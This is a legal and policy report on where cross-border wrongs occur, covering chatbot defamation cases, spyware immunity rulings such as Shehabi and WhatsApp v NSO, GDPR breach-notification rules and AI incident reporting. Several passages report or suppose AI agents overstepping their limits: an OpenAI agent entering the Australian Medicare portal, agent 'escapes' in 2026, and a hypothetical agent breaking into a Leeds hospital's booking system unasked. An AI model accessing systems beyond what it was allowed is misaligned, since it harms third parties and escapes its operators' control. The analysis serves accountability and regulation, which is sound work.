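In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had embezzled money from the group. Walters sued OpenAI in his home state and lost in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also had no damages to recover, because the journalist quickly found out that the claim was false and did not publish it.

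In Walters's case, the chatbot's text had one known reader, who did not believe it. Under any rule that limits damages to the harm suffered in each place, Walters could have sued in only one place and would have had no loss to claim there. If a chatbot falsely accused thousands of people of crimes, each in front of one or two users, the company behind it could win every lawsuit.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, relied on data protection law instead. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. Telling a lie about someone only to that person is not normally defamation, but data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate whether or not a third party reads it. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group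 noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. Under Europe's one-stop system, the Irish regulator may end up handling the complaint because OpenAI's European company is based in Dublin.

In later cases, more people had read the false statements. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who lives in Tennessee, sued Meta in 2025 in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, over false claims that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled within months. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google there because an AI summary above the search results falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts. In September 2025, the German campaign group Campact obtained a Hamburg court order against xAI over false claims about the group's funding that Grok had posted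 on X. All these claimants sued at home or where the company was incorporated. Four or five lawsuits are too few to rule out forum shopping, but it has not been the problem so far.

### What each test would say

Suppose a chatbot tells 40 users that a dentist in Lisbon lost her licence for fraud. Thirty of the users are in Portugal, nine are in Spain and one, a former colleague of hers, is in Melbourne. The developer is American and serves Europe through an Irish subsidiary.

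| Test | Where she could sue | For what damage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's establishment (*Shevill*) | Ireland | All | The American parent may be the real publisher. |
| Centre of interests (*eDate*) | Portugal | All | The answer must identify her. |
| Mosaic (*Gtflix*) | Spain, and perhaps every other member state | Only that country's | It is unclear when an answer is "accessible". |
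| Place of reading (*Gutnick*) | Portugal, Spain and Victoria | Damage to her reputation there | One reader in Victoria is worth very little. |
| Focal point (*Calder*) | Probably no American state | None | Nobody at the company was writing about her. |
| Section 9 of the Defamation Act | Not England | None | No reader was there. |

Portugal is the obvious place for the dentist to sue. The centre-of-interests test suits chatbots best because it depends on the victim, not the text, so it works however many versions of the answer exist. The EU rules cover only defendants based in the Union, so the dentist would want to sue the Irish subsidiary rather than the American parent. Holmen could use the same approach in Norway, because the mosaic and centre-of-interests tests also apply under the Lugano Convention, a parallel treaty.

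The place of the act is harder to find. For websites, Hogan explains, it is where somebody decided, expressly or tacitly, to put the content online, and courts presume that to be the operator's seat. But nobody decided to call the dentist a fraud, and the closest human decision was to release the model, probably in California.

Under the mosaic approach, it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is "accessible" in a country where nobody has asked for it. Nobody in Sweden had asked about the dentist, so if only existing answers count, no Swedish court can act. That would fit *Coleman v MGN*, a 2012 case that Hogan cites, in which the Irish Supreme Court declined a libel claim because there was no evidence that anyone in Ireland had read the online article. If it is enough that the chatbot would have given the answer to a Swede who asked, the dentist can sue in all 27 countries over a text that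 exists in three. *Gtflix* leans towards the broad reading, because accessibility is the only condition it allows. The narrow reading makes more sense, since an answer that nobody received has not damaged the dentist's reputation.

Under the narrow reading, a claimant could create a forum in France by having a friend there ask the chatbot the question. English law has a precedent for this. In 1848 the Duke of Brunswick sent an agent to buy a 17-year-old newspaper that had libelled him, and the court treated the sale as a new publication. Jameel's case, which gave little weight to readers from the claimant's own side, is a better guide for chatbots.

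Courts could apply the single publication rule to chatbots in two ways. If each answer is a separate publication, a victim could file a new lawsuit, with a new deadline, after every conversation. If the release of a model counts as one edition, the deadline of a year or two might expire before anyone asks the chatbot about the victim. Legislators designed the rule for identical copies, and a fair version for chatbots would probably count the deadline from when the victim learns of the answer.

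Removal is difficult too, since there is no page to delete, but a provider can block certain answers. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because it described him as a convicted criminal. Such a filter also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name. A provider could apply it in one country only, which makes it more like blocking access than deleting a page. If Hogan is right that blocking is divisible, a Spanish court could order a Spanish filter, even though under *Bolagsupplysningen* it could not order the removal of a web page.

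The rule from the Auschwitz survivor's case is also harder to apply when people share a name. If a chatbot mixes up two dentists called Ana Silva, the name alone does not identify either, but the true details it adds, such as a town or a university, would. The answer about Holmen contained enough of these details to satisfy the rule.

Whichever test applies, the dentist first has to learn that the answers exist. She could count the copies of a newspaper and, with some effort, the visits to a web page. But only the provider could search its logs for her name and report that 40 people had asked about her, nine of them in Spain. No defamation rule requires the provider to search them unless she sues.

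## Hacking from abroad

When the writer and reader of a libel are in different countries, courts have mostly placed the wrong where the reader is. They agree less about where a hack happens when the intruder and the computer are in different countries, even in cases with nearly the same facts.

In two lawsuits, exiles alleged that the governments they opposed had used a program called FinSpy to spy on their home computers from abroad. An American court held that the wrong had not happened wholly in the United States. The British Supreme Court held that the foreign government had acted in the United Kingdom.

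Both cases were about state immunity, the rule that one country's courts normally cannot hear claims against another state. Many countries make an exception for injuries on their own territory, and to apply it a judge has to decide where the wrong took place. In ordinary civil cases, judges can often avoid that question by relying on where the damage occurred.

### A computer in Maryland

Kidane is the pseudonym of an Ethiopian-born American who received asylum in the early 1990s and lives in Maryland. He alleged that around the end of 2012 he opened an email attachment that installed the spyware FinSpy, which recorded his family's activities and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. He sued Ethiopia under federal wiretapping law and for invasion of privacy under Maryland law.

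The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lifts a foreign state's immunity for injury or damage that occurs in the United States and is "caused by the tortious act or omission" of the state or its officials. Earlier rulings had read this as requiring "the entire tort", both the injury and the act that led to it, to occur in the country. In *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied that reading and upheld the dismissal of the case because the software had been programmed abroad and the intent to spy on Kidane had been formed there. The installation also began abroad, although it was completed in Maryland when he opened the attachment.

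Kidane relied on two cases in which courts had let the victims' relatives sue. Chilean agents had killed a man with a car bomb in Washington, and gunmen allegedly directed by a Taiwanese admiral had shot another in California. The judges held that those killings were wrongful without reference to anything that happened abroad. The distinction works because a gunman in California, unlike spyware, has his own intent.

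EFF (2017), an American digital rights group that supported Kidane's case, argued in a petition for rehearing that the spyware was Ethiopia's "digital agent" and had operated inside the United States. The court denied the petition. Hayward (2017), in *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, called the ruling a dramatic and unexplained departure from precedent. The ruling left Kidane without a remedy against Ethiopia in American courts, although he, his computer and his family were all in Maryland.

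### Two computers in England

Saeed Shehabi, a leading figure in Bahrain's opposition, has lived in the UK since 1973, and Moosa Mohammed, a photographer and activist, has lived there since 2006. They allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from around September 2011, probably from outside the UK and through a server in Bahrain. They say they found out in 2014 and that the discovery caused them psychiatric injury, and they sued for harassment. Bahrain denies the allegations, but the courts assumed they were true when deciding whether Bahrain was immune from the suit.

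Section 5 of the UK's State Immunity Act 1978 removes immunity for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". In a case about hacking from abroad, the High Court ruled against Bahrain in 2023, as did the Court of Appeal in 2024. Lord Justice Males compared hacking a computer to burglars emptying a safe, and called it "artificial and unprincipled" to treat what happens on the hacked machine as merely an effect of something done abroad. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi and another* (2026), the UK Supreme Court agreed by three votes to two.

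The majority relied mainly on the wording of section 5. It requires "an act" in the UK, while the American statute refers to "the tortious act", so a British claimant does not have to show that everything happened there. The majority also compared section 5 with a 1972 European treaty on state immunity, which lifts immunity only if the person who caused the injury was in the country at the time. Parliament left out that condition, and the majority thought it had done so deliberately.

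The three judges then held that an act includes one done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means". Otherwise, a state would have to answer for sending an assassin to Britain but not for flying a drone carrying a bomb in from abroad.

Lord Leggatt, dissenting, argued that people can act only where they are. If someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, the shooting takes place in Scotland and only the injury occurs in England. On this view, a hacker who types commands in Bahrain acts only in Bahrain. Lord Leggatt objected that once judges separate an act from the person doing it, they have no clear way to tell acts from effects. He also thought the majority's reading of the 1978 act made Parliament break the treaty that the act was meant to let Britain join.

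His reading is probably closer to what legislators had in mind in 1978, when no one was worrying about foreign hackers disabling a hospital. The majority's reading makes better sense now, because it does not reward states for keeping their staff at home. But Lord Leggatt pointed out that it still produces an odd result. A state can be sued if its hackers make a dissident ill but not if they cause huge financial losses, because section 5 does not cover financial loss.

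The case now returns to the High Court, six years after it began. In *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026) expect disputes over whether a state was behind the spyware and whether the spying caused the injury. Only one such claim has succeeded so far. In 2026 the High Court awarded Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in the UK, about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and over £2.5 million for lost earnings. Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases where a state contests the evidence.

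Anstis and colleagues also discuss *Wieder and Guarnieri v the United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights took another view of where surveillance happens. Two people outside the UK complained that British intelligence agencies had intercepted their communications. The British government argued that any interference with their privacy happened abroad, where the two people were, but the court held that it happened in the UK, where the agencies worked. Anstis and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with *Shehabi*. The two rulings are consistent if spying consists of several acts, some on the target's computer and others in the office where analysts search the data.

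### Servers in California

In 2019 WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. According to the digital rights group Access Now, they accused NSO of using WhatsApp's servers to put Pegasus on the phones of over 1,400 people in 20 countries. They sued in California, although NSO was in Israel and the phones were around the world.

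NSO first tried to claim its customers' immunity, arguing that it had no part in choosing targets and only followed its customers' directions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit (re hacking WhatsApp users)*, a district judge rejected this in 2020 because NSO was a private company, even if it acted for foreign states. An appeals court also ruled against NSO in 2021.

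The court also needed personal jurisdiction, meaning power over this defendant. As in the American libel cases, the defendant's own conduct had to connect it to the state. To show that connection, WhatsApp said NSO had accessed its American relay servers at least 176 times over ten days in May 2019, including 43 times in California, as Just Security reported. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held that NSO had purposefully directed its conduct at the Californian servers, and found it liable for the hacking.

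The ruling against NSO is a weaker precedent than it looks. The law firm Pearl Cohen explains in *NSO Found Liable for Violating the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* that NSO had let only Israeli citizens in Israel see the Pegasus code. As part of the penalty, the judge concluded that NSO had deliberately targeted the servers in California, so nobody had to prove that NSO cared where the servers were. NSO probably did not care.

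Courts may give less weight to a victim's location than to a server's. Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, sued NSO in Virginia, where she lived. A federal court dismissed her case in 2023 because it lacked jurisdiction over NSO, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025. ThePrint reported in December 2024 that claimants had lost or dropped several other suits against NSO because of personal jurisdiction issues.

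In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. In October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. Courthouse News reported that she capped them because she did not have enough evidence to call NSO's behaviour "particularly egregious".

She also permanently barred NSO from hacking WhatsApp. This matters more to users than the damages, which were awarded to WhatsApp, because the order covers users wherever they live. NSO told the court that such an order could put it out of business, according to SecurityWeek. It has appealed the liability finding, the ban and the damages, and outside groups were filing briefs in May 2026.

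### Why criminal law accepts overlapping claims

Criminal law lets several countries claim jurisdiction over the same hack. Article 22 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that many countries outside Europe have joined, requires each member to claim jurisdiction over hacking committed on its territory. Under the treaty's explanatory report, this includes attacks from abroad on computers in the country. Members normally also claim jurisdiction over offences their own citizens commit elsewhere. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, follows the same pattern and also lets a state claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of its citizens or the state itself. Governments accept the overlap because they would rather have several countries able to prosecute a hacker than none. The country with the damaged computer may be unable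 to arrest anyone, and the country where the hacker lives may not want to. If several members of the Budapest Convention claim a case, they consult, where appropriate, on which should prosecute.

In a 1990s extradition case, Vladimir Levin was accused of working from St Petersburg to move money out of accounts on an American bank's computer in New Jersey. The United States requested his extradition while he was in British custody. The English judges thought it artificial to place his act in only one country but, since they had to choose, chose New Jersey. Lord Leggatt found the case unhelpful on immunity but accepted that a criminal court may rely on results in its territory.

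### An agent that picks its own target

In all these cases, people chose whom to spy on or steal from, but AI agents can choose their own targets, as OpenAI's agent did when it entered the Australian Medicare portal. Suppose engineers in San Francisco start an agent in a data centre in Iowa and ask it to collect public figures on hospital waiting times. Without being told to, the agent gets into the booking system of a hospital in Leeds, which keeps its records on a rented server in Frankfurt. Appointments disappear, and the delay seriously harms a patient in Leeds.

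| Approach | Where it places the intrusion | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Entire tort (*Doe*) | Partly in the United States, so not wholly in any other country | An agent usually runs outside the system it enters, so few cross-border intrusions would ever qualify. |
| Hacked computer (*Shehabi*, majority) | Germany, and perhaps England | The hospital may not know which country its server is in. |
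| Human actor (*Shehabi*, dissent) | San Francisco | People in several offices may have trained, equipped and started the agent. |
| Deliberate targeting (*WhatsApp*) | Possibly nowhere abroad | No person aimed at the hospital. |
| Criminal law | Germany and the United States, and perhaps England | Hacking offences generally require intent. |

The American appeals court relied on the intent to spy, which Ethiopia's agents formed abroad. Nobody at the AI company intended a break-in, so the patient would probably sue for negligence, and any carelessness took place in San Francisco. An AI agent that selects its own target resembles the gunman more than FinSpy did. But the gunman was in California, while the AI agent's processing stays in Iowa and only its commands reach Frankfurt.

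The *Shehabi* majority has the most useful rule for agents. It held that the word "act" does not distinguish between human and non-human agency, so a court could find an act in the country of the hacked computer even with no person at the keyboard. But the act must also be attributable to the defendant. Bahrain's operators allegedly controlled the spyware, whereas an AI company would say it had ordered research, not a break-in. NSO's similar argument about its customers did not persuade the judge, and an AI company that runs its own agent could not attribute the hack to a customer. After the incidents of 2026, it would also have trouble saying it could not have foreseen an escape.

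Lord Leggatt's objection is more serious for agents than for spyware, because an agent may contact thousands of foreign servers in a day, and each reply happens on a computer abroad. If entering a private file is an act in the server's country but requesting a public web page is not, the difference must depend on whether the agent had permission, not on where the server is. Permission may be unclear if someone left the file exposed by mistake.

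His own rule gives a simpler answer for the hospital, but it would place almost every escape in the country where the developer's staff work. If it governed incident reporting, reports would go to California but not to Leeds or Frankfurt.

None of these courts treated the location of the data as decisive. In the hospital example, the records are on a server in Frankfurt and describe people in Leeds, and if the agent copied them, the copy may be in Iowa. The location of the data could point to three countries, and the hospital could change one of them by switching cloud companies.

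### What carries over to a private company

Immunity cases contain the most careful reasoning about where a remote act happens because the statutes require judges to answer that question. Private companies have no such immunity, so a claimant suing one can usually rely on where the damage occurred instead. In *Ashton v Rusal*, a 2006 English case, the claimants accused a Russian aluminium company of hacking their computer system in London. The judge let them serve the claim in Russia because they had suffered significant damage in England. He added that substantial acts had also occurred in London, since "the safe was opened from afar". The patient in Leeds could make the same argument about damage without showing where the server was.

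The limits on the kind of harm do not apply to private companies either. The hospital could sue the AI company for its financial losses, which section 5 would exclude if a foreign state had run the agent. The entire tort rule protects only states, so it would not help a private spyware company sued by a Maryland resident. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *Crossing Digital Borders* that the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Shehabi* also matters for private organisations whose online activities have significant effects in the UK.

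Victims may find it harder to sue in American courts when the developer is foreign. If a laboratory in Shenzhen was testing an agent and the agent strayed into a server in California, the laboratory could argue that it had not targeted anyone there. *WhatsApp v NSO* would help the victim only if the laboratory's records showed some deliberate choice, or if the laboratory refused to hand them over and the judge inferred such a choice.

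Immunity matters again if a government runs the agent. Under *Doe*, an American victim could not sue a foreign government over an agent operating from abroad. A British victim could sue only for personal injury or damage to tangible property, and would have to show that the agent's act was the government's. Victims might instead sue a private company that supplied the agent, because it could not rely on the government's immunity, as NSO found.

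Australia's computer offences already cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so its criminal law could cover the Medicare break-in even though OpenAI is in California. Proving that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in would have been harder. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering could remove the need to prove intent, but it would again raise the question of where the offence happened. In Lord Leggatt's view, people fail to act where they are, which would put OpenAI's failure in California. The Australian parliament could avoid that argument by tying the offence to harm in Australia.

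## Data breaches and the single lead regulator

If the agent in the Leeds example had copied patients' records, the hospital would have had 72 hours to tell Britain's data protection regulator, wherever the server was. The duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and which Britain kept in its own law after Brexit. The GDPR had to deal with much the same problem as AI incident rules, because one company's breach can expose the data of people in dozens of countries. For cross-border cases, it uses the company's seat as the main connecting factor.

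### From a leak to a regulator

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify a national data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Australia's scheme similarly puts the duty to report on whoever holds the information. Under Article 33, the controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it can send the details in stages. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the affected people directly.

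Each authority normally acts on its own territory. When a company handles data across borders, Article 56 makes one of them the lead authority, which is the company's only point of contact in the case. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The main establishment is usually the European head office, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data.

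In late 2018 criminals tricked staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their logins for the travel site Booking.com, and obtained the details of more than 4,000 customers. Booking.com has its headquarters in Amsterdam, so it had to send only one report, to the Dutch authority, whatever countries the customers came from. It sent the report 22 days late to the authority, which fined it €475,000.

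### Twenty-seven notifications or one

The seat rule does not cover companies without a seat in Europe. Such companies usually have to appoint a representative in one member state. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the original guidelines suggested that notifying that state's authority of a breach was enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, dropped this reading in March 2023. Its revised Guidelines 9/2022, which the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes, state that "the mere presence of a representative" does not give a company a lead authority. The company must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live.

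If an American chatbot company leaks the chat histories of users in all 27 EU member states and learns of the leak at nine on a Monday morning, its notifications are due by nine on Thursday morning.

| The company's presence in the EU | Notifications due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 or more | The authorities of every member state |
| A representative in Dublin but no office | 27 or more | The same |
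| An Irish subsidiary that decides how the company uses Europeans' data | 1 | The Irish Data Protection Commission |
| Offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin, with all decisions taken in California | Probably 27 or more | The authorities of every member state |

Twenty-seven notifications in 72 hours means one every two hours and forty minutes. The real number may be higher, because Germany has a separate authority for each of its 16 states. Orrick (2022), another law firm, put the total at 42, which would match one authority in each of the other 26 countries plus Germany's 16.

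The last row follows from the Board's 2024 opinion. A European head office counts as the main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses the data and has the power to put those decisions into effect. This condition may not apply to a company with one European office, because Article 56 accepts a "single establishment" without requiring this. A company with one small office in Dublin could therefore have a single lead regulator, even though a company with large offices in three capitals could have none if it makes those decisions outside Europe.

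The Board's 2023 change is harsh on small foreign companies, but there is a good reason for it. The lead authority can reach the staff and assets of an office that takes decisions, while a representative may have little more than an address.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office passes some incident reports to the country of the provider's representative. This is close to the arrangement the Board abandoned, though the AI Office at least sees the reports itself, which no central body did under the old data protection guidelines.

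### Changing regulators by changing offices

The seat rule lets a company influence who supervises it, and some large companies have changed regulators by reorganising. The French authority fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019 over how Google obtained consent for personalised advertising. The authority could fine the company because Google's Irish company did not yet make the decisions about that data. The Irish company became responsible for European users' data the next day, under a change announced the month before.

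TikTok set up its European headquarters in Ireland while the Dutch authority was investigating it. The Dutch authority could then rule only on a violation that had already ended, which was TikTok's use of an English privacy statement that Dutch children could not read. It fined TikTok €750,000 in 2021 and left the rest of the case to the Irish authority. The Board had accepted in a 2019 opinion that the lead authority can change in this way until an authority reaches its final decision.

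OpenAI's case began with a data breach in March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, payment details. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so the Italian authority could act alone. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the breach to it. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. By then it had an Irish company, and the Italian authority passed the question of any continuing violations to the Irish regulator.

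This is forum shopping by the company that has to report, whereas in the *Bier* line of cases the claimant chose the court. Unlike a claimant, who chooses after the harm and for one dispute, the company chooses in advance for every future incident, and the people affected have no say.

None of these moves proves that a company went to Ireland for lenient treatment. Google and Facebook opened their Dublin headquarters years before the GDPR, and low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce explain much of Ireland's appeal. But under a seat rule, a company that picks a country for its taxes also picks its privacy regulator, whether or not it intends to.

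### Is the Irish regulator too mild?

Ireland has issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines and €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion total since 2018, according to the *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper. TechCentral.ie notes that critics have long accused the Irish authority of siding with large technology companies against consumers, but the fines seem to be evidence against this.

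Part of that total exists only because authorities in other countries insisted on it. Under Article 60, the lead regulator sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead does not accept an objection, the Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority within a month or two, and the lead must follow its ruling.

The first dispute to reach the Board, in 2020, was about a late breach notification. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made protected tweets public and affected at least 88,726 people in Europe. Staff at the American parent had assessed the problem days before the Dublin company heard of it. The Irish authority held that the Dublin company should have known by 3 January 2019 at the latest, five days before it reported the breach. A company therefore cannot delay the notification deadline by leaving the news with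 its foreign parent. The Irish authority proposed a fine of between €135,000 and €275,000, while German authorities wanted at least €7.3 million. The Board told the Irish authority to raise its proposed fine, and it set the final amount at €450,000.

Later disputes raised fines by far more. The Irish draft against WhatsApp proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In the case over Meta's transfers of data to the United States, the Irish draft contained no fine, and the Board's ruling led to a record fine of €1.2 billion. Those two increases come to about €1.4 billion, a third of everything Ireland has imposed. Because other regulators pushed for these increases, Ireland's total is poor evidence that its own regulator is strict.

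The dispute procedure does less to prevent delay, because other authorities can object only once the lead regulator has produced a draft decision. Facebook reported in September 2018 that attackers had got into user accounts, about three million of them in Europe. The Irish regulator issued its decision in December 2024, more than six years later, and fined the company €251 million. No other authority objected. In an emergency, an authority can act within its own country for up to three months. Norway's authority used this power in 2023 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising, and the Board then had the Irish regulator extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

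In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on cross-border enforcement that should shorten the wait. From April 2027 the lead will normally have 15 months to investigate, and up to 27 in the most complex cases. Under the longer limit, the Facebook inquiry would have ended in early 2021. The deadlines will apply to future investigations like the Irish inquiry into Grok. The regulation also sets common rules for accepting complaints but doesn't change how the lead is chosen, so the Irish regulator will still lead on the big American platforms.

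### Reports per country

Breach notification is also the best evidence of how a reporting duty works when 27 countries apply the same law. A DLA Piper survey found that authorities received an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363 the year before. The survey also covers Britain and three other countries outside the EU, and some countries' figures are partly projected from incomplete data for the year.

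| Country | Notifications in the year | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.79 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.86 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 40.97 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.65 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.04 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.37 |

The Netherlands files 163 times as many breach notifications per person as Romania. Italy has more than three times as many people as the Netherlands but files a sixteenth as many notifications. The location of multinationals' European headquarters cannot explain this, since Ireland has the greatest concentration of them and reports half as often as the Netherlands. Dutch companies may hold more data than Italian ones, but are unlikely to hold 55 times as much per person. Most of the gap probably comes from habit, the advice authorities give and what companies expect to happen if they don't report a breach.

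If the whole EU reported data breaches at the Dutch rate, its authorities would receive about a million notifications a year instead of fewer than 150,000. The counts cannot show whether the Dutch report too much or other countries too little. AI incident reports will probably vary in the same way, so a chatbot fault that hurt Dutch and Romanian users equally could look like a Dutch problem.

### The newer cyber rules

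Two later EU laws keep the seat rule but give companies without a European office a single regulator to deal with. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital services. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Most organisations report in the country where they are established. Cloud providers, search engines, social networks and some other digital services report only in the member state of their main establishment, which is where they mostly make decisions about managing cybersecurity risk. If that does not settle it, the main establishment is where they run their security operations or, failing that, where they have the most staff.

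A digital company with no office in the EU reports in the country of its representative. If it has not appointed one, any member state where it offers services can take legal action against it. If an incident concerns two or more countries, the country that receives the report must tell the others.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to makers of hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Early warnings are again due within 24 hours. Companies file them on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and address them to one national emergency response team. Under Article 14, reproduced by Springlex (2024), this is the team of the member state where the company mostly takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity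 or, if that can't be determined, where it has the most employees. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a guide to the act, the first test may lead to a development site instead of the registered office.

A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU works down a list, using the information it has, and reports to the first country that fits:

1. the country of the authorised representative that acts for the largest number of its products
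2. the country of the importer that places the largest number of its products on the market
3. the country of the distributor that supplies the largest number of its products
4. the country with the most users of its products

A manufacturer that reaches the fourth step may send later reports to the same team, so it does not have to recount its users every time.

| Law | First report normally due | Company with a European head office | Company with no European office |
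|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours | Lead authority | Authorities of every member state where affected people live |
| NIS2, digital services | 24 hours | Country where it takes cybersecurity decisions | Country of its representative |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Country where it takes cybersecurity decisions | First country that fits the list |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | Country where the incident occurred | Country where the incident occurred |

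The list in the Cyber Resilience Act is better drafted than anything in the AI Act on the same point. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives only one fallback, whereas the last option on the list always identifies a country if the product has any users in the EU.

It also carries less risk of forum shopping, even though a company can choose its representative. The team that receives the report must normally forward it through the platform to the teams of other countries where the product is on sale, though it may delay this for security reasons. The teams also leave enforcement to the market surveillance authorities and mainly help to contain attacks, so a company gains little by looking for a lenient team.

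### A single entry point that the member states do not want

One attack on an American company with no European office could require 27 notifications under the GDPR, one under NIS2 and one under the Cyber Resilience Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace these separate filings with a single EU entry point run by ENISA. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The entry point would forward data breach and cybersecurity reports to the right national bodies, but it would not cover AI incidents.

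The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has rejected the central part of the plan, a single portal for reporting incidents. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed it in the Council's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Agence Europe reported that several governments thought the system too complex and feared that storing reports of weaknesses from across the continent in one place would endanger national security. CENTR, which represents Europe's national domain registries, argues that a single portal would mainly help companies from outside the EU, because most European companies already answer to one country's supervisor.

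On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Council wants an entry point in each member state, an EU-level information point, and provisions for more harmonised and cross-border notification. Unless those provisions ensure that a report filed in one country reaches the others, the American company could still have to file with 27 national entry points.

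Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. It had none in late October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). By early December, a split in the largest party group had stopped Parliament's internal talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that is lobbying for changes to the text.

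The Commission also proposed that companies report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and that they have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. DLA Piper thinks regulators want to cut the large number of notices so that they can concentrate on serious ones. But the higher threshold would hide more of the harm that is spread across many companies, such as a small leak at each of 500 companies, all caused by a flaw in one supplier's software.

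A shared platform could reduce the need to choose between one regulator and many. Every affected country could see a report as soon as the company filed it, while one authority ran the case and the others kept their right to object. The company would file only one report, and the Maltese authority would not depend on the Irish authority to learn that Maltese users were among the victims.

### Applying the model to AI

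An AI agent's escape resembles a data breach in that it happens at a particular time, and the developer's logs should show which computers the agent reached. The GDPR requires a report when a data breach puts people at risk, even without proof that anyone was harmed. A similar rule for unauthorised access by AI agents would have covered the Medicare break-in, which hurt nobody. That rule would have to apply to the developer, whereas the GDPR's applies to the holder of the data.

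The rule for companies without a European office transfers less well to AI incidents. A company that leaks its customers' data usually has their addresses, so it can warn them and work out which countries' authorities to notify. The maker of a recruitment tool may know nothing about the applicants, and the women in Grok's images may never have used X. In the example of slight bias in twenty countries, even complete records would show only that about 50 women in each country had lost an interview because of the bias, not which 50 of the 4,050 the software rejected. Nobody could notify those women individually, and a rule that depends on where victims live would have to be applied using only the total for each country.

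If companies report to the authority where they have their seat, a provider that finds a bias in its combined data can report it without locating any applicants. That authority would then receive one report about the whole fault. The law would still need to require the provider to look for the bias, because the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of a breach.

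Outside the EU, the seat rule would lose most of its safeguards. The other European authorities can accept an Irish lead regulator because they apply the same law and can object to its draft decisions and outvote it. A worldwide seat rule for AI incidents would send most reports about the leading American models to California. Australia could not object to a Californian decision the way the German authorities objected to the Irish fine for Twitter, and under SB 53 it has no right to see the report.

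## Medicines, medical devices and aircraft: pooling cases that no country sees alone

EU medicines law once required reports to go to the country where an incident occurred, as Article 73 of the AI Act does, but the EU replaced that rule with a shared database. In 2007, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gave a drug company that heard from a health professional about a suspected serious reaction 15 days to tell the member state "on whose territory the incident occurred". Article 73 has the same normal deadline and almost the same wording.

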